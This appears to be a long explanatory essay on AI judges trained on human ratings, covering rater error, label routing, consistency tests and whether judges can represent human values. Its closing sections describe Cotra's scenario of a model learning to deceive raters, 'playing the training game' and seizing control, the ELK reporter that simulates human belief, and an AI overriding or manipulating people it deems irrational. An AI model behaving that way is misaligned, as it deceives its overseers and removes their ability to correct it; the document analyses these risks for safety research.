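A developer can at least see these habits in the weights. To find out whether any kind of fitting has copied a mistake, the developer can test the judge, before and after fitting, on pairs with a checked answer, including some that most raters get wrong. If agreement with raters rises while accuracy on those pairs falls, the judge has learned the mistake.

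### Whether judges resemble the crowd or the experts

The result of fitting also depends on which raters the developer hires. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowd workers and two experts compared each of 10,461 pairs of answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Even on these pairs, the crowd and the experts picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. On another 14.4%, one group chose a winner and the other called it a tie.

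We can't count these disagreements as crowd mistakes, because nobody checked which side was right. The experts disagreed among themselves on 50.1% of all pairs, so their labels are an unreliable standard. Jha also compared labels from MT-bench's own authors with labels from its experts, with no crowd workers involved, and found opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 clear items.

Jha then ran three open-weight judges on a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs. The table covers the pairs where each judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

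| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Lean toward crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

The choice of raters can affect which judge a developer keeps. Gemma scores 0.5 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B when experts supply the labels and 1 point lower when the crowd does. These gaps could easily be chance, and the judges' scores cover different pairs.

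The lean toward the crowd is fairly weak evidence. When Jha included pairs on which a judge's verdict depended on the order of the answers, the lean shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two judges its margin of error extended to zero. An earlier test of Qwen3.6-27B on half as many pairs had shown no clear lean. The judges were also unreliable. Swapping the order of the answers reversed their preference on 24–45% of pairs, and when only the output format changed, one judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of 500 items.

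Jha suggests that companies mostly train open-weight models on ratings from paid crowd workers, which could give the models a crowd's tastes before anyone uses them as judges. The models would then copy the crowd's mistakes indirectly, but Jha couldn't test this without knowing what data the three models had trained on. Jha withdrew an earlier explanation, based on noise in the labels, because it predicted that more consistent judges would lean further toward the crowd, and they leaned less.

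The judges could also resemble the crowd without having learned from it if both rely on surface features, as Bavaresco and colleagues suggested. Comparing a model before and after training on human ratings would help separate these explanations.

### When a judge does better than its labels

A model trained on flawed labels doesn't have to reproduce all the flaws. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small models on correct labels and had them label new items, mistakes included. They trained larger models on these labels, then compared them with equally large models trained on correct ones. Their measure is the share of the gap that the larger model closes:

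gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

For example, if the small teacher is right 60% of the time, the large student 70% and a large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the model trained on correct labels. This was typical when GPT-4 learned ordinary language tasks from a teacher about as capable as GPT-2. Adding a training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident predictions raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%.

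The students could do this because they had already learned a lot from other text. A few labels may be enough to show such a model that the task is to pick the correct answer, which it can then do better than its teacher. But the more closely it fits the labels, the more of the teacher's mistakes it copies. In some of the experiments, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, simply fitting the labels should make the student imitate the teacher perfectly.

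Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones. That may not hold for human raters, because language models are trained on a great deal of human writing and may imitate human errors more easily than those of a small model. Mistakes that follow a simple pattern, such as trusting a confident tone, should be especially easy to learn.

The results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, the task most like a judge's. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" labels were themselves human preferences, so even this recovery doesn't show a judge improving on human raters. If the raters preferred flattering replies, a student that recovered the whole gap would also rate those replies higher.

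A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the teacher's accuracy and calibration limit the student, and that too much training on the teacher's labels hurts the student's performance. Under certain assumptions, the student improves on its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. That guarantee can't settle a dispute between a judge and its raters unless there is reason to think the assumptions hold for them.

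Many judges are general-purpose models that follow a written prompt and haven't been fitted to the raters they disagree with. GPT-4o, for example, wasn't tuned to match the TREC assessors, so it couldn't have learned their mistakes from their labels. A new reader sided with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors. The model may still share mistakes with people in general, because developers often train such models on other people's ratings.

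Fitting could even explain why some judges are more biased than people. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a judge that predicts their majority choice will pick it every time. This cannot fully explain the bias toward flattery, because the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored sycophantic answers and the disinterested raters did not. The judges must have learned that preference elsewhere, perhaps from users rating replies to their own messages.

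## What else could a judge be fitted to?

A developer who doesn't want a judge to learn the crowd's mistakes can buy better labels, weight the raters differently or give them more information. The developer can also choose a judge without using human labels, by testing whether each candidate's verdicts contradict each other.

| Option | What it can correct | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
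| Expert labels for some items | Mistakes that experts recognize | Experts' time | Experts share a mistake |
| People label only what a model finds hard | The model's mistakes on those items | Some human labels | The model is confident and wrong |
| Estimating each rater's reliability | Careless or contrary raters | Many labels per rater | A careful minority loses influence |
| Evidence, critiques or debate | Facts that raters overlook | Preparing and reading the material | Raters copy the helper's mistakes |
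| Rating after the consequences | False expectations | Waiting, or building a simulator | The simulator is wrong |
| Consistency tests | Contradictory verdicts | More model calls | The judge is consistently wrong |

### Sending only some items to people

Experts are expensive, but a developer may need them for only a small share of the items. A model can label the rest if there is a way to find the items it gets wrong.

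Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, looked for labels that didn't fit the overall pattern. GPT-4o first predicted which of two answers people would prefer. The researchers trained a reward model on these predictions, then picked out pairs where it scored GPT-4o's choice barely above the other answer, or below it. They replaced GPT-4o's labels on some of these pairs with human ones, trained a new reward model and repeated the process.

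Accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for only 6% of the dataset. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Having people label the same number of random pairs helped much less. The researchers also had to count each human label several times and leave out doubtful model labels. Without these steps, five rounds of human labeling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%.

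"Accuracy" here means agreement with the datasets' own human labels, so the method makes it cheaper to reproduce the raters' judgments, including their preference for replies that match the user's beliefs. But the savings could also pay for better labels. A developer who needs human labels for only 600 of 10,000 pairs can spend 16 times as much on each label for the same budget.

Routing can also determine whose label to use on each item. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had a model and crowd raters check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. They ran the model 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced the model's label with the raters' majority vote. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried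 similar rules on a mix of knowledge questions, long documents and conversations that might involve deception.

| | Fact-checking | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Routed by confidence | 89.3% | 69.3% |

Routing helped with fact-checking because the model's confidence was informative. People were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences sent to them, while the model was right on 60.5% of those sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff that worked best on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. However, a range of other cutoffs also beat the model alone.

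On the mixed tasks, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which items should go to people. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing would have reached 77.8% accuracy. GPT-5-mini is no longer a strong model, and a better one would leave people fewer mistakes to correct.

A confidence rule can also guarantee a level of agreement with people. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a cheap judge answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the item to a stronger judge. On part of Chatbot Arena, this method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while covering almost 80% of the items. The guarantee applies only to agreement, so a judge that confidently favors flattering answers, as the voters do, would satisfy it.

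When people's preferences differ, a developer also has to decide whose labels to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to predict simulated people's preferences from their profiles. Its method collects true labels where the predictions are likely to be worst, and can give extra weight to people whom the model represents poorly or to a chosen group. With true labels for 20% of comparisons, it closed 75–86% of the gap between training on predictions alone and training on true labels alone.

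The method finds likely errors by comparing the small model with three larger ones. If the small model gives a choice a 90% probability and the larger ones average 30%, the expected squared error is 0.57. If the larger ones also average 90%, it is 0.09. So when all the models make the same stereotyped prediction about someone, the method is unlikely to collect the label that would correct it.

### A limit on saving gold labels

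Gold labels can also correct a judge's scores, and there is a simpler way to do it than with sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a judge passes 60% of a new model's answers. Experts label a random 200 of them and find that the judge's pass rate on those is 20 points too low. The developer then adds 20 points and estimates that the new model is right 80% of the time:

estimate = judge's pass rate + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate on the same 200 answers)

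This removes the judge's bias on average, but the result is only as precise as the estimate of that bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge can help, even with unlimited free verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail labels and the gold ones, using the judge is worth multiplying the number of gold labels by at most:

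1 / (1 − ρ²)

They proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The factor is then at most two, so a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 gold labels still needs at least 500.

This is because such a judge raises too many false alarms. Suppose the new model is right on 80 of 100 answers and the judge agrees with the gold labels on 80 of 100. If the judge fails all 20 wrong answers, it must also fail 20 right ones, so half of its failing grades are mistakes. Then ρ² is 0.375 and the factor is 1.6. If the judge instead fails 10 right answers and passes 10 wrong ones, the factor is only 1.16.

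The proof makes several assumptions:

- Each answer simply passes or fails.
- The developer draws the gold-labeled items at random.
- The estimate has to be right on average, whatever the judge's bias.
- The judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right.

The last condition is natural when judging an answer is about as hard as writing one. If judging is much easier, the limit is higher, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could be worth up to a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for the standard correction method.

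In tests on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the gain from judges that gave plain verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-bench, the gain from using GPT-4 as a judge stayed below a factor of two for all six models.

This limit is consistent with the much larger savings in *RLTHF*. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues chose which items to label and trained a reward model on the labels, whereas Dorner and colleagues asked how precisely a random sample can measure one model's score.

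Skipping the correction can make scores imprecise and even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A gets those 80 and five others right, and model B gets those 80 and 15 others right. Scored against the judge's answers, A gets 95 because it repeats 15 of the judge's mistakes, and B gets only 85 because it repeats five.

The limit also applies to crowd raters. If the crowd's majority is less accurate than the tested model, collecting more crowd labels reduces the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

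The effect of a correction also depends on whether the gold labels show the same preference as the judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judges that favor longer answers. It helped on a benchmark whose gold labels didn't show that preference. On SummEval, where summary length and human score had a correlation of 0.79, it made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. We can't tell from that correlation alone whether the longer summaries were better or just impressed the raters.

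### Estimating which raters to trust

When only some of the raters are unreliable, a developer can try to discount them. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value α for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers A over B) = sigmoid(α × (rA − rB))

If A scores one point higher than B, a rater with α = 1 picks A 73% of the time, one with α = 0 guesses at random, and one with α = −1 picks A 27% of the time. A rater who reliably picks the worse option is still informative, because the model can reverse their choices.

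Training estimates the scores and the trust values together. The table shows how often this recovered the right ranking rather than its reverse in 200 runs with simulated raters.

| Raters | Right direction |
|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 contrary | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 contrary | 0% |

The method can't do better in the last case because reversing every score and every trust value leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the labels fit both versions equally well. Training starts with the same trust value for every rater, so it settles on the version the majority supports. In a larger test with ten raters, the method found the right version about 99% of the time whenever reliable raters outnumbered contrary ones.

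Real crowds are more likely to share a particular weakness than to be contrary about everything. Suppose every rater gives more weight to a confident tone than to correctness, as in the earlier invented example. The model then fits their choices perfectly by treating every rater as fully reliable and learning the same reward for confidence, and the labels contain no evidence that tone shouldn't count.

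Adding one careful rater wouldn't fix this. Suppose this rater ignores tone and picks the right answer 73% of the time on every kind of pair, while the others are right about 68% of the time on the same mix of 100 pairs. If the misled majority sets the scores, the best-fitting trust value is about 0.42 for the careful rater and 1 for everyone else, even though the careful rater is the most accurate. A well-informed minority has the same problem with Dawid and Skene's method.

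A single trust value also can't represent a rater who is good at arithmetic but easily flattered. Testing each rater on a few items with verified outcomes would help with arithmetic, but not with questions that nobody can check.

Hosseini and colleagues used only simulated raters, and their other tests involved controlling simulated robots, so we don't know how well the method would separate real people rating text.

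### Giving raters more help

A rater who missed a fact might choose correctly with more time or better information. For example, the readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues didn't have enough time to finish the passages, so more time would probably have helped.

Giving raters more time may help less when two answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), graduate-level researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two answers from the same model. In a related test, two graduate students judged each such pair, one in each order, and their verdicts conflicted 33% of the time. Some of those conflicts may be differences in taste, which more time wouldn't remove.

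Help from a model can save raters time, but they may just copy its answers. Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of an assistant that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Raters relied too heavily on versions that showed the verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and quotations worked better, because it helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When raters with this help handled the sentences the model was unsure about, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

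As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that steered them toward a verdict made them less accurate. A developer would therefore need to keep testing the assistant on experienced raters.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed raters the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on items where it was least confident. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from items where the model's suggestion was correct. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those items and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on items where the suggestion was wrong.

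Breaking a question into smaller parts and asking people about the parts the model was unsure of raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages, but it didn't help people detect deception. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues suggest that the parts covered the conversation's topic rather than whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

Written critiques have had a similar limit. Jain and colleagues describe earlier work in which CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

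People with good tools can still produce better labels than people without them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checked several ways of labeling against human-made gold labels. On one group of items, people alone matched 81% of the gold labels, people working with language models matched 87%, and adding similar past examples raised this to 93%. On another group, the figures were 76%, 77% and 84%. The tools helped most on objective tasks, where a model can look things up.

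Debate gives the rater arguments for both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI models or a conversation with a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer only half the time. People were more accurate after the debates and less likely to abandon a correct belief. This shows that debate is safer than an adviser that is often wrong, but it doesn't show that debate works better than giving people good evidence without the arguments.

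Debate may help human raters more than it helps model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a test in which AI judges' accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after they heard a single adviser, and from 85% to 79% after they heard a debate, though the second drop could be due to chance. When Feng and colleagues had copies of one model debate before giving a verdict, the verdicts were usually less consistent. A panel of different models that voted without debating was usually more consistent than its best member.

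If raters get help from the judge under test or a similar model, those who copy its mistakes will appear to confirm them. The developer should record each rater's choice before showing any help, then check a sample of the changed labels against verified outcomes. If raters switch from right to wrong nearly as often as from wrong to right, the help is changing their labels without making them much more accurate.

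### Rating after the consequences

Some advice looks good only until the rater acts on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a shopping chatbot whose customers can't see all of a product's features. One customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the televisions has it. A chatbot that says one does may earn a good rating if the customer rates it before discovering the truth.

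The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase, when the customer knew whether the product met the requirement. Falsely promising that a television has 8K resolution can still persuade the customer to buy it, but the second version gains less from doing so because the customer knows the promise was false when giving the rating.

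They then had 200 people use the finished chatbots in a simulated store. Buying nothing scored 0 for utility, and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
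| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although the honest one served people much better. A judge fitted to those ratings would have learned almost no preference for the honest chatbot.

The people in this study only tested the chatbots. The training ratings came from Llama 3.1 70B, which played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The study therefore shows that people benefit from a chatbot trained this way, but it doesn't show whether people who saw simulated outcomes would have given equally useful ratings. The outcomes were also unusually simple, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't.

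In the missed birthday dinner example, a simulator would have to predict how the friend reacts to an apology or to silence. If it wrongly predicted that friends soon forget such things, it would mislead every rater who saw the prediction. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more sophisticated simulations. Waiting for the real outcome avoids the simulator's mistakes but is slow.

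### Judging the judge by its consistency

Feng and colleagues tried to do without human labels. Their test contains 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which takes 19,500 comparisons and costs less than $7 with a cheap model. They estimate that human labels at the same scale would cost about $82,000.

The test checks for two kinds of contradiction. In the first, the judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places. In the second, its verdicts don't fit any ranking, for example because it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The score for the second kind is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

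The table shows how often verdicts changed when the order changed. The easy set has answers from six models of very different ability, and the hard set has six answers from the same model.

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Human raters | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Feng and colleagues take the human figures as evidence that human labels are an unreliable gold standard. But a different person judged each order, so the human figures include differences in taste, while the models' figures measure whether one judge contradicts itself.

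If the answers have a true ranking, at least one verdict in the circle of A, B and C must be wrong, and we can tell this without human labels. Some of these mistakes are also easy to reduce. When judges wrote one set of criteria per question and used it for every pair, order reversals fell by 16% and ranking contradictions by 11%.

But counting contradictions gives only a minimum number of mistakes. A judge that always picks the longer answer never changes its verdict when the answers change order, and its preferences always form a ranking. It would get a perfect score on both tests even if every longer answer were wrong.

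The more consistent judges tended to be more accurate. Across 13 models, the consistency scores had rank correlations of 0.79–0.89 with error rates on two other benchmarks. At least one of those benchmarks uses human labels, so this test still relies on people. The models also differed greatly in ability, and weak models are often both inconsistent and inaccurate.

The correlation could stop holding if developers fitted judges to be consistent. A judge might then learn a simple rule, such as preferring longer or more confident-sounding answers, because such a rule is easier to apply consistently than a careful check of the facts.

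## Can a judge overrule its raters and still represent human values?

When a judge disagrees with its raters, its scores may reflect their values more accurately than their own ratings do, or may replace those values with something else. The difference matters most when a developer uses the judge to specify values for another AI system, because that system learns to pursue whatever the judge scores highly.

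### The argument that models already specify human values

Early writers on AI risk often thought that describing human values to a machine was a major problem. In a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, you ask a genie to get your mother away from the center of a burning building, and the genie throws her out. The wish left out her health and many other things you care about, and nobody knew how to write the full list into a program.

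*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that language models have made human values easier to specify. Barnett holds that an adequate specification only has to judge outcomes about as well as ordinary people do. In his account, GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones "with fidelity approaching an average human," and he expected later models to fix most of the remaining errors. GPT-4 also gives its judgment openly when asked, whereas a model that understood human values but lied about them or stayed silent would be useless as a specification. A developer can therefore describe an outcome to the model, ask how good it is, and use the answer as a reward for training another model.

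Barnett claims only that this would give developers an adequate description of human values to train the other model on, not that it would make the model care about those values. Much of the dispute in the comments on Barnett's post is about this distinction. Barnett was criticizing earlier writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both worked. Yudkowsky replied that it had never seemed hard for a superintelligence to "predict what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down," and that the hard part was shaping what the system prefers. Barnett answered that the post already included this concession.

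Soares also doubted the description itself, arguing that ordinary people can't directly say what is worth pursuing, or at least "not in the right format for hooking up to a superintelligent optimization process," though careful people could do it indirectly. Another commenter argued that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short specification, but doesn't solve any part of the problem. Others replied that a model can take in the full context of a decision and judge far more cases than a stranger on the phone. Barnett accepted that a human-level description could still have "weird bugs" if a much more capable system pursued it to the extreme.

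Zvi Mowshowitz raised the objection most relevant to rater error. Developers trained GPT-4 on human feedback, so it tends to give answers that look sensible to people like those who gave the feedback, whether or not the answers are sensible.

### What agreement supports

By Barnett's standard, a judge specifies human values if it reproduces the judgments of ordinary people, so agreement with raters is direct evidence that it does. A judge that agrees with raters about as often as they agree with each other has come close to meeting this standard, at least for the kinds of question in the test. Several of the judges described earlier agree with raters that often.

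But in the parable, you want your mother to be safe, not just to hear that she is. A rater who reads a false report of her rescue will approve of the outcome, and a judge that matches this rater will approve too. Agreement between the judge and its raters therefore supports Barnett's argument only when the raters understand what they are rating.

Suppose raters choose between two answers on 100 items and would reverse 20 of their choices if they learned the relevant facts. A judge that agrees with 80 of their original choices could match all 100 of their informed choices or as few as 60.

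Validating a judge by its agreement with human raters shows that it matches their ratings, including the mistaken ones. A judge that departs from the ratings may be more faithful to what the raters want, but agreement can't show this, so a developer needs some other reason to trust it. To have one, the developer must be able to tell ratings that express what people value from ratings that are mistakes.

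### Why ratings can't separate preferences from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone isn't enough to separate a person's values from their biases. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and p turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any R, some p fits, because we can choose a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed behavior.

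The invented rater from earlier gives more weight to a confident tone (1.5) than to correctness (1). At least three explanations fit this rater's choices.

| Explanation | What the rater values | How the rater chooses | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Correctness (1) and confidence (1.5) | Tends to pick the answer they value more | Right and confident |
| Bias | Correctness (1) | The same, but overrates confident answers by 1.5 | Right, in any tone |
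| Reversal | Errors (1) and hesitancy (1.5) | Tends to pick the answer they value less | Wrong and hesitant |

These explanations predict the same probabilities for every possible pair of answers, so even unlimited ratings couldn't show which is correct. But the judge should pick the confident wrong answer if the rater has a taste for confidence, and the hesitant right one if the rater has a bias.

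Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that this preference doesn't help. Reversing both the values and the way of choosing adds almost nothing to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. One of the simplest explanations is that people value doing exactly what they do, which would mean that no rating is a mistake.

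Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, but don't prove, that a realistic account of human bias takes much more detail. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language to measure length. But the basic tie between explanations doesn't depend on the informal argument or the choice of language.

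The theorem still applies if raters are asked why they chose an answer, because their replies are behavior too. Looking at how a person reaches a decision might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Her call could mean that she wants to win money and is judging her chances by the cards, or that she wants to flatter Bob by losing and is judging her chances by how confident he seems. Seeing that Alice calculated the odds from the cards would suggest she wants the money, but an observer would first have to identify correctly what each part of her thinking represents.

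### Assumptions that would break the tie

People routinely judge that others have made mistakes, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about values and rationality that don't come from observation alone. A developer who lets a judge overrule a rater is also relying on a normative assumption.

Many methods assume that people tend to choose what they value, apart from random mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues made this assumption in a 2008 method for learning rewards from behavior, and developers usually make it too when they fit a Bradley-Terry model to ratings. The assumption rules out the reversal, but it treats the preference for confidence as something people value. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman instead assume that people may have specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate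 the biases and preferences together. Their approach helps only with the biases included in the model.

Researchers including Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman explain some biases as sensible ways to save mental effort. In theory, this explanation could help predict people's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that the approach treats human goals as roughly the same as what evolution selects for.

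A developer could also measure a bias on a task with a clear goal. If raters who were told to pick the correct sum still favor confident answers by 1.5, tone is misleading them. The developer could then subtract 1.5 from the effect of tone in ratings of advice. But this assumes that tone misleads raters about advice in the same way, and some raters may want advice that sounds confident.

Expert labels, checked outcomes and raters' revised judgments also rest on assumptions. Replacing a crowd rating with a dietitian's verdict on an allergen assumes that the rater wants to avoid an allergic reaction, which hardly anyone would dispute. No assumption so widely accepted supports a counselor's view of how much comfort should matter. A checked outcome, where one exists, is the strongest basis for overruling a rater, but it assumes that the rater wants the correct answer, as someone counting integers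 presumably does.

Raters' informed second thoughts depend least on anyone else's values, because the raters are correcting themselves. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which of several choices was rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one answer. Other research has found that question order can change how people describe their own values. A rater's reversal is therefore better evidence of their values if it holds up after someone other than the judge presents arguments for both sides, in different orders. A reversal that holds up supports the claim that the judge's verdict represents the rater's values better than the original rating did.

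### Reporting the facts or predicting what people would believe

These problems could remain even if a developer validates a judge on questions that raters answer reliably before trusting it on harder ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. For each possible plan, it predicts what a camera will show, and people judge whether the predicted footage looks good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage would look fine even though the diamond was gone. To predict that footage accurately, the system must have some internal information about the tampering. The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

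They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" turns the system's information about the vault into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person who saw the footage would believe. If a convincing fake has replaced the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

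A judge could report which answer is right or predict which answer raters will pick. If raters are always right, both methods give the same verdicts. When raters are wrong, the verdicts can differ, and training favors predicting the raters' choice because that method copies their mistakes.

Removing every mistake from the training labels would only make the two reporters fit the labels equally well, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would then find. If training naturally favored the direct translator, a few wrong labels might do no harm. But the number it could tolerate might be very small. They consider a case in which a billion training examples could contain no more than about one mistake.

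They also suggest ways to make mistakes less harmful:

- Penalize an answer only when people are confident that another is better.
- Train a model to point out how a human label might be wrong.
- Recheck labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter.
- Train several different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers one proposed fix, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could still earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

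The vault is a worst-case thought experiment, so it doesn't show that today's judges merely simulate people. The risk is greatest for judges trained heavily on ratings.

The distinction also applies more clearly to facts than to values. Christiano and colleagues focus on straightforward questions, such as whether a camera shows what is really happening. A judge may have information about how hurt the friend was by the missed dinner, but it may have no hidden answer to how much the user should care. It could report the facts and let the user decide how much they matter.

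### When raters' mistakes reward deception

Rater error could also give a capable model a reason to deceive people. Cotra (2022) makes this argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, using the story of a company that trains a model on many kinds of task, largely with human feedback. The company builds the most powerful model it can and takes only basic precautions against an AI takeover. Cotra also assumes that this kind of training can produce a model that does advanced scientific research by itself. Under these assumptions, Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not.

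In the story, Alex learns a great deal about the world, including how people train and rate it. Because raters make systematic mistakes, deception sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding this than by reporting it. Alex learns to appear safe and to deceive people when that increases its reward, which Cotra calls "playing the training game." After the company releases many copies of Alex, people understand less and less of what the copies do. At some point, Alex's best way to increase its rewards is to seize control of them.

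Suppose training includes 1,000 tasks, and raters make mistakes that Alex could exploit on 20 of them. An honest model earns full reward on 980 tasks, while a model that deceives only when that raises its reward earns full reward on all 1,000. If better raters make only five such mistakes, the honest model still earns full reward on only 995. It can match the deceptive model only when no exploitable mistakes are left. Cotra adds that more thoughtful raters would push Alex toward exploiting the mistakes they still make. Using a judge to overrule raters has the same limit, because the model can then exploit the judge's mistakes, though it helps if these are rarer or harder to find.

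Cotra acknowledges that manipulation during training wouldn't be catastrophic by itself, since students and politicians do similar things. It becomes dangerous if the model carries the same strategy into a setting where it has far more power. Some people have suggested to Cotra that training might settle on honesty because it is a simpler strategy, even if deception earned slightly more reward. Cotra replies that it would be risky to rely on training that is good enough to produce such a capable model but imperfect in exactly the way that keeps it honest.

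A commenter in the discussion of Barnett's post gives a more general reason for optimism. Models acquire the habits that training reinforces, and developers can give more detailed feedback as a model's mistakes become subtler. For example, a model that learned never to lie could later learn the exceptions people make. This argument is good when raters can recognize a bad response, but most of them can't when the error is systematic.

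The evidence so far supports the early steps of Cotra's argument better than the later ones. Raters reward some wrong answers, and Wen and colleagues found that training could make wrong answers more persuasive, although their setup had serious flaws. Those experiments don't show a model planning to exploit its raters, and a model can learn to sound confident without such a plan.

### When people can no longer correct the judge

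A developer who worries about rater error could go too far and presume that the judge is right in every dispute. Suppose raters reject 70% of the judge's verdicts on flattering advice. Flattery may be misleading the raters, or the judge may be wrong about what they want. A developer who always blames the raters would draw the same conclusion if they rejected 90%, so no rating could count as evidence against the judge.

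Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an AI system that considers a person irrational can expect to serve the person's goals better by taking over their choices than by leaving them alone. They call this case for taking control "the darker side" of Milli and colleagues' argument that a robot shouldn't blindly obey an irrational human. They also note that their mathematics doesn't capture self-determination. Many people value making their own decisions, so overruling them can take away something they value even when the judge is right about everything else.

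A system can also cause the agreement that seems to justify it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. A judge could similarly persuade raters to agree with it if it supplied all the facts and arguments they used to reconsider their ratings.

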